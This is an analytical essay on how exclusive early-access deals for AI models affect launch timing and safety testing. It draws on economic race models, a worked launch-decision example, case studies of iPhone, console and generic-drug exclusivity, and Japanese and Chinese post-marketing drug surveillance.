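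*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models firms that can watch each other and change their plans. In a simple example, two companies are preparing similar AI assistants. Because testing improves the product, the first to launch earns 40 + 5t if it launches in month t, up to 100 in month 12. The second to launch earns 60. If one company plans to launch in month 12, the other can launch in month 11 and earn 95 instead of 60. The first company then prefers month 10, and so on until month 4, when the leader also earns 60 and neither company gains by launching earlier. The race to launch first eliminates eight months of testing and the leader's entire advantage.

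The race doesn't always happen. Suppose the two companies could launch together in month 12 and earn 96 each. A company launching alone in month 11 would earn only 95, so both would wait. Fudenberg and Tirole show that late joint adoption is possible when the gain from going first is small enough. In Hendricks's version, even slight doubts about a rival's ability to innovate can prevent the race.

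An exclusive period removes one source of this pressure, since nobody else can launch the same model before the partner does. It doesn't stop firms with their own models from launching first. Those firms may respond by speeding up or by dropping out. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can make rivals abandon a race, unless they can leapfrog the leader. A rival developer about to finish a stronger model can leapfrog the partner, so it is more likely to race than a small company that only resells other people's models.

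Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, added safety to such a model. Each of two firms can launch an AI product now, or test it for one period and launch later. With probability λ the product is unsafe and costs its firm L. A safe product earns 1 per period if its firm has the market to itself. A firm that launches first with a safe product later keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half. If tests detect every unsafe product, launching now teaches nothing extra, and its immediate expected profit is

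E = (1 − λ) − λL.

If E is negative, the two firms together would do better to wait. But going first also brings a later gain. When both periods count equally, that gain is

P = (chance that both products are safe) × (k − 1/2).

Suppose λ = 20% and L = 4.5, so that E = 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the products share all their flaws, so that both are safe 80% of the time. A firm that launches now has an immediate loss of 0.1 if it launches alone, or 0.05 if both launch and share the market. If the first firm keeps 70% of the market, P is 0.16, which exceeds both losses, and both firms launch now. At 55%, P is 0.04, which is below both losses, and both wait. At 60%, P is 0.08, which is between the two, so each firm does whatever it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues attribute early launches in such cases to the "fear of missing out". News of an exclusive deal could prompt such a launch by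 convincing a rival that the partner is about to launch.

In their model, firms can also wait too long. If tests are poor and the firms' products have the same flaws, each firm may wait for the other to launch and reveal them. An exclusive launch could then make rivals more patient, because they can learn from the partner's launch without taking the risk of launching first.

Even a firm without rivals may not wait. In the same model, if both periods count equally, a monopolist never delays a launch for a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe products, preferring to learn from use whether the product is safe. Like Gans's case for fast adoption, this result assumes that use reliably reveals the danger and that withdrawing the product ends it. An exclusive partner with millions of users and a low recognition rate could not count on either.

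### Launching in steps when competitors are close

Rivalry can also lead the developer to shorten the exclusive period. *Waterfall and sprinkler new-product strategies in competitive global markets* (Kalish, Mahajan and Muller, 1995) compares launching in one country after another with launching everywhere at once. It extends the Bass model of adoption by assuming that satisfied buyers in the home market make buyers abroad more willing to adopt. Waiting before going abroad therefore has a benefit. A developer might similarly let one partner's success reassure everyone else.

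In the paper's main example, two firms already sell at home and must choose when to enter an equally large foreign market. If they coordinate, they enter in period 4, and each earns a present value of 114,455. If one breaks the agreement and enters in period 3, it gets 119,286 and the other gets 109,610. The other responds, and the process ends with both entering in period 1 and earning 113,596. Each firm ends up with less than 1% below what it would have earned by coordinating, while entering one period before the other would have earned it about 4% more. A modest benefit from waiting therefore doesn't stop firms from entering early when they can take customers from each other.

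Launching in steps remained profitable under some conditions. Both firms waited until period 2 if the foreign market had 100,000 potential buyers instead of 300,000. They also waited if buyers in both markets adopted the product about half as fast, so that it stayed on sale for longer. Weak competitors and high entry costs had the same effect. Few of these conditions apply to a frontier model. General release usually opens a much larger market than the partner's, and a newer model may replace the current one within months.

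Kalish and colleagues assume that news from the first market is good. If early customers might discover an expensive fault, the developer would have another reason to wait, but it would still have to weigh the expected savings against the customers it would lose in the meantime.

### How much safety a lead can buy

In the best-known race model of AI development, the leader has a reason to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The parameter e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it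 as a disaster.

If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each team chooses

s = μ / (e × n),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. The table gives the probability of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
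| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the next team divided by e. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.8 reduces that chance to 20%. By this logic, a partner whose exclusive model puts it far ahead can be careful, while five firms with the same model would have no lead over one another.

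But in this model a team cares only about finishing first, so it loses nothing by using its whole lead to improve safety. A commercial partner earns money for every month it is ahead, so it may prefer to keep its lead and profit from it. The model's race also ends with a single winner, whereas companies can keep releasing products for years.

In later models, too, splitting an industry among more firms increases haste. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that fragmentation moves a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can stop developing a dangerous technology but cannot start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they can stop together, though no earlier than a monopolist would. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster.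 In this model, however, the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so an exclusive contract for a finished AI model would affect that danger only indirectly, for example by funding the development of the next one.

People in an experiment also took more risks when they feared falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, which also depended on their early moves, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. If companies behave similarly, an exclusive deal could lead the partner to take fewer risks and the firms that lost the deal to take more. But a short game is weak evidence of how companies would behave, since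 they have lawyers and reputations to protect.

### One partner's launch decision

A single example can combine several of these forces. A partner has exclusive rights to a model for 12 months and expects a profit of 10 a month, or 120 in all. The model is ready, but there is a 20% chance of an incident that would cost 150. One more month of testing would halve that chance to 10%, which reduces the expected cost of an incident by 15. The partner would bear half the cost of an incident, and its customers and the public the other half. Testing therefore saves the partner

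0.10 × 150 × 0.5 = 7.5.

If the exclusive period ends on a fixed date, the partner loses a month of exclusive profit by testing for a month. The delay costs it 10, so it launches without waiting.

If the exclusive period starts at launch, a partner that delays launch to test still gets its full 12 months. At an interest rate of 1% a month, postponing a profit of 120 by one month costs about 1.2, so the partner tests.

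A rival with its own model might launch during the month of testing and eliminate the exclusive profit, whereas customers would stay with the partner if the partner launched first. A 5% chance that the rival launches during that month adds 0.05 × 120 = 6 to the cost of delay, for a total of 7.2, and the partner still narrowly chooses to test. At 10%, the cost is 13.2, and the partner launches without testing.

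The last column of the table shows how much of an incident's cost the partner would have to bear before it preferred to test.

| When the period ends | Monthly chance that a rival launches first | Cost of a month's delay | Partner's decision | Share of the cost needed for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 0% | 10 | launches | 67% |
| Fixed date | 5% | 15.5 | launches | over 100% |
| 12 months after launch | 0% | 1.2 | tests | 8% |
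| 12 months after launch | 5% | 7.2 | tests | 48% |
| 12 months after launch | 10% | 13.2 | launches | 88% |

With a fixed date and a 5% chance of a rival, even a partner that had to pay for all the harm would launch at once. A developer that wants a careful partner can therefore achieve more by changing when the exclusive period starts than by negotiating over liability, as long as rivals are not too close. But each month of testing would then also postpone general release, so the developer will probably insist on a latest starting date. After that date, the partner's incentives are again those shown in the first two rows.

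A fixed date is even worse if the number of users grows over time. On the S-shaped curve calculated earlier for a six-month period, more than a third of all use comes in the last month. A partner that starts a month late loses that month, the most profitable one, because the whole curve shifts later.

In four of the five rows, a month of testing would save the public and the partner together more than it costs the partner, yet in two of those four the partner launches without it. Most of the 13.2 in the last row would not be lost to the economy, because the rival would earn much of it. However, waiting does not protect the public if the rival launches an equally untested product in the meantime.

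The result depends on several assumptions. Each extra month of testing probably finds less than the last. If every extra month halves the remaining risk, the savings are 7.5, 3.75, 1.9 and 0.9, so a partner whose period starts at launch and who has no close rival would test for three months and then stop. If a rival could also destroy the exclusive profit after the partner's launch, launching early would protect less of that profit. The cost of delay would be about 5.5 at a 5% monthly chance and 7.8 at 10%. The decisions stay the same, but the one at 10% is now very close.

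The example also assumes that the partner keeps its exclusive profit after an incident. If an incident soon after launch also ended the exclusive business, testing would protect about 120 on top of the 75 in direct costs, and the partner would test in every row. This is probably the best economic argument for exclusivity, since a partner with a valuable business to lose has more reason to protect it. The argument applies only when people connect the harm with the model, as in a public scandal. If the 150 consists of many small injuries and people recognise only a tenth of them, testing saves the partner 0.75, less than the cost of delay in any row.

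Half the cost of an incident is 75, which a small company may not have. If it could pay only 30 before going bankrupt, testing would save it 3, and a 5% chance of a rival would be enough to make it launch. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how the risk of insolvency and the race for market dominance distort how much care AI firms take. It proposes mandatory insurance against catastrophic harm, with insurers enforcing minimum precautions. A large software company is less likely to go bankrupt, but it can reach more people on the first day.

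Waiting may not even protect the firm that waits from the worst dangers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the common belief that a large enough potential disaster will restrain a race. If a rival's mistake would ruin everyone, a firm that holds back still faces that risk and gives up the chance to win.

Finally, the example assumes that the deal doesn't affect when the rival launches. If the announcement of exclusive access made the rival hurry, raising its monthly chance of launching first from 5% to 10%, exclusivity would cause the partner to stop testing, even though it was meant to give the partner time to test.

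## Studies that measure how exclusive periods change what rivals do

In the example above, the partner's decision depended on whether an exclusive deal raises a rival's monthly chance of launching from 5% to 10%. We can't work out the size of that effect from theory, but economists have measured related effects for smartphones, video games and generic drugs, where some companies had exclusive periods and others had to respond.

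### The iPhone and its rivals

From the summer of 2007 until February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network. Exclusive deals for phones were common, but most lasted six to twelve months. Customers of Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile who wanted an iPhone had to change networks or buy a different smartphone. *Pricing and Entry Incentives with Exclusive Contracts* (Sinkinson, 2016) estimates how much the iPhone deal helped the companies that made Android phones.

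Sinkinson simulated how the same market would have looked with the iPhone on every network. The data come from monthly surveys of about 20,000 people between November 2008 and December 2010, and from measurements of dropped calls in 90 local markets. Each network charged the same price everywhere, but its quality varied from place to place. If people keep buying iPhones where AT&T drops many calls, they must want the phone enough to tolerate the network. Comparing markets therefore separates the appeal of the phone from the appeal of the network.

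Sinkinson simulates 126,000 customers who choose whether to keep their phone and contract or pay to switch. He adjusts their tastes until their choices match the surveys, then makes the iPhone available on all four national networks from the beginning. The Android makers' profits over the 26 months fall by $1.4 billion, with a 90% interval of $0.9 billion to $2.1 billion. The study values each phone at $168 to its maker, so exclusivity gave the Android makers about 8.5 million extra sales. For comparison, HTC, one of the most successful Android makers, had an operating profit of $750 million in 2009.

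The companies shut out of the deal helped to bring this about. Verizon began selling a wide range of Android phones in 2009 and spent heavily to promote them. Prices mattered too. In an earlier draft, Sinkinson (2011) describes a simple market in which identical networks sell two equally good phones. If both phones are on every network, each maker earns 0.50. If one phone becomes exclusive, its maker and network together earn 0.78. By the same equations, the other maker's profit rises to 0.56, because the exclusive phone becomes more expensive, which lets its rival charge more. A company that needed 0.53 to cover the cost of developing a phone would enter only if its competitor's phone were exclusive.

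But higher profits for rivals do not prove that they launched earlier. Sinkinson says the data cannot identify how much the probability of entry changed. Google bought the company that developed Android in 2005, two years before the iPhone went on sale, so the project was already under way. The AT&T deal may have brought in more manufacturers or made them work faster, but the study measures only their reward for doing so.

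The size of that reward is also uncertain. The simulation keeps phone prices and the number of Android apps fixed. With fewer Android users, developers would probably have written fewer apps, so the true loss could be larger. The estimate was about $1 billion in the 2011 draft, and the study was still a working paper in 2020. A theoretical paper, *Exclusive Handset Arrangements in the Wireless Industry*, notes that an exclusive deal may lead a rival phone maker to compete less aggressively and may weaken the exclusive maker's own incentive to improve its phone. This is compatible with Sinkinson's result, since weaker price competition helps make the market attractive to newcomers.

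The rivals' success may also have shortened the exclusive period. By 2010 Android phones were outselling iPhones in the United States, and Apple and AT&T renegotiated their five-year deal after three and a half years. Sinkinson considers this consistent with the theory, because exclusive rights to a phone are worth less to a network once customers have good substitutes.

The 8.5 million extra Android sales also matter for safety, because exclusivity reduced use of one product but increased use of its competitors. Suppose an exclusive deal keeps 50 million people from using an AI model for six months, and 20 million of them use a rival's model instead. If the two models are equally harmful per user, the deal prevents 60% of the harm those 50 million people would have suffered. If the rival's model is two and a half times as harmful, the deal prevents none, and if it is more harmful than that,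 the deal increases total harm. A developer that counts only its own users would not notice the difference between these cases.

The study also estimates which network would have paid most for the iPhone. If prices had stayed the same, Verizon would have gained more from exclusivity than AT&T. Once prices could adjust, AT&T would have paid up to $19.1 billion and Verizon $11.7 billion, because AT&T would have lost many customers if Verizon had got the phone, while Verizon's better network protected it from competition. By threatening to give a rival the phone, Apple could get an estimated $145 from AT&T for each phone it sold or could have sold without exclusivity, compared with $79 if the alternative had been to sell through every network. Katz and Shapiro's theory of licensing predicts this kind of difference. An AI developer that sells exclusivity to the highest bidder may likewise get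 the partner with the most to lose in its own market, which is not necessarily the one best equipped to monitor the model.

Orange's exclusive rights to the iPhone in France provide some evidence on whether a sole partner invests more. The competition authority ended those rights early. According to Sinkinson, the authority found that Orange had invested €16.5 million in connection with the iPhone, against €222 million in profits, and that Orange had no significant investment to protect. This weakens the general claim that exclusivity encourages partners to invest, although investing in network equipment is different from investing in finding faults.

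### Exclusive games and the leading console

A games console resembles an AI partner in that customers buy it largely for products that other companies make. In *Vertical Integration and Exclusivity in Platform and Two-Sided Markets*, Lee (2013) studied the American console market from 2000 to 2005. Sony released its PlayStation 2 in October 2000, and Microsoft's Xbox and Nintendo's GameCube followed a year later. The PlayStation 2 sold almost twice as many units as the other two combined.

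The data, described in a draft (Lee, 2007), contain monthly prices and sales for the three consoles and 1,581 games. In Lee's model, people choose a console partly for the games they expect to play on it. Publishers decide which consoles to support by comparing the extra customers with the cost of adapting a game. Lee infers that cost from publishers' actual choices, then simulates a market in which console makers can neither own games nor sign exclusive contracts for them.

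In the published results, removing exclusive games would have raised console sales by 7%, game sales by 58%, and the benefit to consumers by $1.5 billion. Only the PlayStation 2, already the most popular console, would have gained buyers, so exclusivity had helped the two newcomers.

The online appendix to Lee (2013) shows how much a small console depends on a few successful games. The table gives the estimated change in each console's sales if it lost one of its most popular early games, or if every game were instead available on every console.

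| Console | Without one top game | With every game on every console |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | −0.7% | +19% |
| Xbox | −5.5% | −13% |
| GameCube | −3.8% | −8% |

The Xbox game was *Halo*, which Microsoft published itself. Without it, the Xbox would have lost a much larger share of its sales than the PlayStation 2 would have lost without *Grand Theft Auto III*.

These percentages depend heavily on the model. In a version where customers do not look ahead when they time their purchases, the PlayStation 2 gains only about 6% when every game runs on every console, and the Xbox loses about 6%. In simpler versions where all customers are equally keen on games, PlayStation 2 sales more than double. The PlayStation 2 gains most in every version, but the newcomers do not always lose. Lee's estimate of how much consumers would gain from ending exclusivity also fell, from about $7 billion in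 the 2007 draft to $1.5 billion in the published study.

The simulations leave out some of the most important reactions. The 2007 draft holds console prices fixed and assumes that no console maker enters or leaves the market. Lee notes that consumers would have lost most of the benefit if Microsoft or Nintendo had left, or if nobody had made the games the console makers used to own. The study also uses the consoles' actual launch dates, so it can show that exclusive games made the newcomers stronger but not that they made Sony hurry.

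Exclusivity may have the opposite effect when the market leader has it. Nintendo dominated the video game industry in the 1980s and 1990s and required developers to keep their games off other consoles for two years. It dropped the practice after an antitrust investigation in 1992. Lee's simulations do not cover these contracts. An exclusive deal between an AI developer and a small search company could therefore increase the pressure on the leading search company, while the same deal with the leader could make smaller rivals give up. Only the deal with the small company would be likely to start a race, though it would also give users more choice.

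Some exclusive deals for games last only for a set period, usually about six months. On average, more than half of a game's sales come in its first three months, so a six-month deal covers most of them. An AI model that its developer replaces after nine months would spend two thirds of its commercial life in a six-month exclusive period. The companies left out would have a strong reason to find another model immediately, because they would otherwise get this one only three months before its replacement.

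### The race to make the first generic drug

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine. Its maker can file a shortened application with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the brand's patents may still keep the copy off the market. Since 1984 the law has rewarded companies that challenge those patents. *The Law of 180-Day Exclusivity* (Lietzan and Post, 2016) explains that the first company to file an application asserting that a patent is invalid, or that its own product does not infringe it, can receive 180 days of exclusivity. During that time the FDA cannot approve later applications that challenge a patent on the same drug, but the brand-name company can keep selling its own product.

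A challenge usually leads to a lawsuit. If the brand-name company sues within 45 days of receiving notice, the FDA can't approve the generic until the challenger wins, the two sides settle, or 30 months pass. Korn, Lietzan and Scott write in *A New History and Discussion of 180-Day Exclusivity* that the reward is meant to encourage such challenges. The reward addresses the same free-rider problem that exclusivity solves for shops, since a company that pays to defeat a patent opens the market to every other generic maker.

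Only the first company to file received the exclusivity, so by 2003 companies had people camping outside an FDA building, sometimes for weeks, to hand in the first application. That year the FDA began letting everyone who filed on the first day share the exclusivity, and Congress wrote a similar rule into law a few months later. This removed the advantage of filing hours before a rival, but a company that filed a day late could still miss out on the exclusivity.

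Sharing also makes weak challenges less attractive. Suppose 180 days of exclusivity are worth $60 million and a lawsuit costs $5 million. Counting only that income, a sole first filer needs about an 8% chance of winning to make the lawsuit worthwhile. If six companies share the exclusivity equally and each pays for its own lawsuit, each can expect at most $10 million from winning and needs at least a 50% chance. Competition among the six would lower prices and raise the required chance further. An AI developer could use a similar rule by offering early access to every company that meets its monitoring requirements by a certain date. That would remove the advantage of being a few days ahead, though a company that was not ready might still skip necessary work to meet the deadline.

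The 2003 law also starts the 180 days when one of the first filers begins selling, and a filer that waits too long can lose its exclusivity. This resembles the arrangement in the earlier example that gave the partner the most reason to test, where the period also began at launch and delay was limited. But a first filer can still slow competition by settling with the brand-name company and agreeing to launch later, because its unused exclusivity can block other generic makers in the meantime. The rules on losing exclusivity limit this tactic but have not eliminated it.

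In *When Do Generics Challenge Drug Patents?*, Hemphill and Sampat (2011) find that generic makers' patent challenges have become more common and come sooner after a drug's approval. Over the same period, brand-name companies obtained more patents per drug. Generic makers are more likely to challenge drugs with high sales and drugs with weak patents, especially those that expire later than the basic ones. Hemphill and Sampat conclude that the challenges usefully direct scrutiny at those patents. Generic makers were therefore choosing their targets with some care even while they raced to file.

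Challenging patents earlier did not necessarily bring generics to market sooner. Among 125 new drugs that first faced generic competition between 2001 and 2010, the average time from the brand's approval to the first generic's approval was 12.2 years and hardly changed over the decade. Brand-name companies had responded to the challenges by adding patents. Hemphill and Sampat (2025) call the result "a rough stalemate" in a later review, *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*. A race can therefore take a lot of effort without changing when customers get the product.

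It is hard to say how many of these challenges the 180 days of exclusivity caused. The rule covers all such drugs, so there is no comparison group without the reward, and a drug with high sales would attract challengers anyway. The camping and the same-day applications are better evidence of the rule's effect, because nobody would have needed to file on a particular morning without it.

The race to file also carries less risk to the public than a race to launch, because the FDA must approve each generic before anyone can buy it, however early the company files. The exclusivity itself requires no special safety monitoring, unlike some other drug regimes. An AI partner usually doesn't need a regulator's approval before it releases a product, and if it hurries, it may test less.

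### Reactions in slow and fast markets

These studies show that exclusivity can strengthen rivals or redirect their efforts, but none measures product safety. Sinkinson's figures would look the same whether an Android maker with higher profits spent the money on more testing or on an earlier launch. Lee measures console sales, and Hemphill and Sampat study legal challenges.

The products also took much longer to develop than a new version of an AI model does. Google bought Android's developer in 2005, but in November 2008 fewer than one in a thousand American adults owned an Android phone. A new generation of consoles comes out about every five years. An exclusive period in such markets can last long enough for another company to develop a product in response. A company that had not started building a frontier model probably couldn't finish one within a six-month exclusive period, so the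 fastest reactions would come from developers whose models were nearly ready.

Companies react quickly when they can, even in slow markets. When Orange lost its exclusive rights, it immediately cut the price of one iPhone from €149 to €59 on the same contract, and its competitors charged similar prices. In May 2002 Sony and Microsoft both cut their consoles' prices by $100, and Nintendo followed with a $50 cut. An AI developer with a nearly finished model can change its launch date almost as easily as a price. To test whether exclusive deals cause such changes, researchers would need to know when rivals had planned to launch before the deal was announced, when they actually launched, and which tests they dropped in between.

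## Drug regimes that tie exclusive sale to safety monitoring

Japan ties exclusive sale of a new drug to safety monitoring, as China did for some years. The company that sells the drug has several years without competition from copies, and regulators use those years to learn how safe the drug is. In the United States, by contrast, the 180 days of exclusivity that generic makers compete for bring no extra duty to look for harm. An AI developer that wanted an exclusive period to work as a staged rollout would be attempting something similar to the Japanese and Chinese approach.

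### Patents, data exclusivity and market exclusivity

A patent lets its owner stop other companies from making or selling an invention, such as a molecule or a way of using it. A generic maker normally relies on the first company's clinical trials to get approval. While data exclusivity lasts, the regulator will not approve a copy on that basis, although a rival may still run its own trials. Market exclusivity is stricter, because the regulator will reject even a rival that has run its own trials.

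These protections mostly reward investment in research. Safety monitoring is usually a separate duty that comes with permission to sell a drug, whether or not the seller has rivals. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (Bernaus and Bournissen, 2026) compares the rules of the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan and China. All five give a company 15 days to report a serious reaction that the drug's label does not mention.

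### Japan's re-examination period

Japan has no formal data exclusivity, as *Patent and Marketing Exclusivities 101 for Drug Developers* notes, but one of its safety rules has much the same effect. When the regulator approves a new drug, it sets a period after which it will re-examine the drug. *Partial Revision of "Handling of Re-Examination Period"* (2026), a notice from Japan's health ministry (MHLW), sets this period at eight years for a new active ingredient, ten for most new drugs for rare diseases, and four for a new dose of an existing drug.

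During this time the seller must investigate how safe and effective the drug is in ordinary medical practice. It then has three months to apply for re-examination. The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which assesses drugs for the ministry, reviews the results and decides whether the approval should stand. The review usually takes more than a year, according to *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* (Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka, 2025).

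*Overview of Japanese data exclusivity system and patent linkage system* (Inoue and Kawasaki, 2026) explains how re-examination keeps generics off the market. A company applying to sell a drug may normally leave out data on matters already well known in medicine. That exception does not cover a copy of a drug still under re-examination, so a generic maker would have to supply evidence comparable to the original company's, including clinical trials. This would cost too much to be worthwhile, so generic makers wait until re-examination ends.

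*Reconceiving orphan drug market exclusivity as a conditional public-law entitlement* describes the rule more strongly, as a ban on generic applications. But under the ministry's notice, if an equivalent drug is approved during the period, its seller must also go through re-examination, on a schedule that matches the original's. Any early entrant would therefore have to monitor too, which reduces the free-rider problem without relying on exclusivity.

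The ministry may extend the period to ten years if a drug's long-term effects need study. Since May 2026 it may also add two years, up to a total of twelve, for a company that works out a dose for children. Otherwise the length depends on the kind of drug and not on the quality of the monitoring, so a company that barely looks for harm can keep generics out for the same eight years as one that looks hard.

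### The first six months of sale

Japan's most intensive general monitoring takes place when a drug first goes on sale, and is called early post-marketing phase vigilance. MHLW's *Implementation Method, etc. of Early Post-marketing Phase Vigilance for Prescription Drugs* (2022) sets out the standard procedure. Before a hospital or clinic receives the drug, a company representative explains that it is under special watch and asks staff to report any serious reaction promptly. The representative repeats the request about every two weeks for two months, then about once a month, roughly eight times in all.

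The company must tell the PMDA about a serious suspected reaction within 15 days, even if the label already warns of it. Within two months of the end of the monitoring period, it also files a report with the number of serious reactions of each type, the steps it took and an estimate of how many patients received the drug, which is needed to judge whether the number of reactions is high.

MHLW's *Questions and Answers (Qs and As) on Early Post-marketing Phase Vigilance* (2022) says the visits are meant to keep serious reactions from going unrecognised or unreported. They therefore aim to raise the recognition rate discussed earlier. They do not limit exposure, since the standard procedure does not cap the number of patients.

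Other rules do sometimes slow a drug's spread. Doctors could at first prescribe eldecalcitol, an osteoporosis drug, for only two weeks at a time. The authorities lifted that limit in April 2012, about a year after launch, and prescriptions rose markedly, followed by reports of reactions. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* (Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues, 2015) describes this case in a study of 5,967 reactions to five drugs over their first two years on sale.

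For three of the five drugs, the number of reports peaked within six months of launch, whereas elsewhere it usually peaks after one or two years. For all five, the company learned of a larger share of reactions within two weeks of onset during the first six months after launch than during the next six. Both results are what one would expect if the visits worked.

However, the study by Matsuda and colleagues had no comparison group, because nearly every new drug in Japan goes through early vigilance. *Research on the Situation and Implications of the Early Postmarketing Phase Vigilance* (Narukawa, 2017) also found this in a survey of companies. Doctors may pay more attention to any new drug, with or without early vigilance. One of the three drugs, sevelamer, also received a new warning about intestinal perforation four months after launch, which may have prompted reports. All the researchers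 worked for Chugai, the company whose drugs and records they studied.

Reports of three of the drugs later declined, although shipments generally kept growing. Doctors may have learned to use the drugs more safely, but some probably stopped reporting. After the six months, serious reactions made up a larger share of the reports for every drug, which suggests that doctors stopped reporting minor ones first. An AI partner that stopped asking its users about problems would also receive fewer complaints, and could mistake the drop for an improvement.

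### Recording every patient

For some drugs, the Japanese regulator goes further and grants approval on the condition that the company monitors every patient who takes the drug, either for an agreed time or until it reaches a target number. Of 1,871 approvals between September 1999 and December 2019, 277 (14.8%) carried this condition (Nakao, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022, *Postmarketing all-case surveillance trends and contribution to safety measures*). About 59% of the 277 were for rare diseases and 40% for cancer. The regulator typically imposes the condition when few Japanese patients have taken part in trials and it therefore knows less about the drug.

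Re-examination results were available for 87 of the 277, and the PMDA left all 87 approvals unchanged. For 53 of them, the companies revised the package insert or gave hospitals new information. Those measures drew on the all-patient records in only 14 cases. Most of these were small changes, such as adding a possible reaction to the insert, but one drug received a new warning.

The monitoring produced useful results for about one in six of the 87 drugs, and its evidence changed none of their approvals. These figures may understate its value. Nakao and colleagues left out discontinued drugs, so a drug that proved dangerous enough to leave the market early would not be counted. Counting revised inserts also ignores the value of learning that a drug with little evidence behind it is about as safe as it seemed.

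The count also doesn't show how quickly a company acted. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* (Shibata, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2021), written by employees of Eisai, describes the company's arthritis drug iguratimod. Sales began in September 2012, and Eisai registered all 2,747 patients who started the drug by April 2013. Only 40 of them also took warfarin, a blood thinner, but 19 of those 40 developed bleeding or had abnormal clotting tests. Doctors received a caution about the combination in December 2012, three months after launch. In May 2013, after a patient died, the package insert ruled out the combination altogether.

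If doctors had left 94% of reactions unreported, the median given earlier, Eisai would have heard of about one of the 19 cases. Recording every patient revealed a danger that affected less than 1% of them. Even so, banning the combination took eight months. If other companies had been free to sell iguratimod after six months, they would have entered the market between the caution and the ban.

Shibata and colleagues also report that the warnings reduced harm. The monthly rate of liver problems fell by about half after a caution about the liver in May 2013. This is weak evidence, because reactions were most frequent around the eighth week of treatment and no new patients had joined the study since April. As more of the group passed the riskiest weeks, the rate would probably have fallen anyway.

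### Harms reported before and after approval

Watanabe and Narukawa (2016), in *Characteristics of safety information obtained from postmarketing observational studies for re-examination*, compared the rates of adverse reactions found before and after approval for 176 Japanese drugs. Some drugs had several uses, which gave 206 pairs of rates. In 182 pairs (88.3%), the trials before approval found a higher rate than the observational studies afterwards. The rates should be similar if monitoring after approval is as thorough as a clinical trial.

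Patients in ordinary practice might really have fewer reactions, for example because they take a drug for a shorter time. To check this, Watanabe and Narukawa looked at 45 drugs that had also gone through clinical trials after approval. The reaction rate before approval was higher than the rate in these later trials in only 56% of pairs, close to what chance would produce. The drugs had not become safer once on sale. Researchers found fewer reactions when they watched less closely, mostly missing the common ones that doctors already expected.

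This happened even though hospitals had signed contracts to take part, usually under protocols that required them to report every adverse event. In an earlier survey cited by Watanabe and Narukawa, 32% of doctors said such studies had no scientific validity, and 43% said they didn't need any. A contract that requires an AI partner to report incidents could fail in the same way if the partner's staff see the reports as mere paperwork.

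The studies also use a standard design that often does not fit the question being studied. Most follow about 3,000 patients, regardless of what earlier trials suggested about the drug. That number gives a 95% chance of seeing a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000. The studies have no control group, so if a patient has a heart attack, it is hard to tell whether the drug caused it. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* covers 24 compulsory Korean studies that also had no comparison group. Effectiveness in those studies never differed significantly from that in earlier trials.

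Ishiguro and colleagues report more favourable results over a longer period. They followed the official risk plans of 38 drugs for eight years after approval. The number of important risks listed as established rose from 155 to 198. Of the 43 additions, 29 were new and 14 had previously been only suspected. They attribute 35 of the 43 to safety monitoring, but they made this attribution whenever official documents did not credit a trial.

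Monitoring under the same plans rarely clears a drug of a suspected risk. At approval, the plans listed 119 suspected risks. Eight years later, companies had confirmed 14 and removed none from the list. Japan's guidelines have no standard for removing a risk, and studies without control groups can seldom rule one out. An exclusive period for an AI model could likewise reveal faults without producing convincing evidence that the model is safe enough to release to everyone.

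### China's monitoring period and its replacement

China once linked exclusivity to safety more directly than Japan. Article 34 of the State Council's *Regulations for Implementation of the Drug Administration Law* (2002) allowed the drug regulator to set an observation period of up to five years for a new drug "based on the needs for protection of public health". During that period the regulator could not approve any other company to make or import the drug, which in effect gave the manufacturer market exclusivity. The article does not specify what the manufacturer had to monitor.

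The next article promised six years of data exclusivity, but the authorities never issued the detailed rules needed to implement it, according to *China Releases Comprehensively Revised Implementing Provisions of Drug Administration Law*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The observation period was therefore probably more useful to a company that wanted to keep rivals out.

China's revised drug regulations, which changed more than 90% of the articles, took effect on 15 May 2026. They give certain drugs for rare diseases up to seven years of market exclusivity and certain children's medicines up to two. *China Released Drug Trial Data Protection Implementation Measures* (Che, 2026) sets out the new working rules for data exclusivity. An innovative drug gets six years, an improved version of an existing drug gets four, and the first Chinese generic of a drug sold only abroad gets three. Competitors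 may still apply using their own data.

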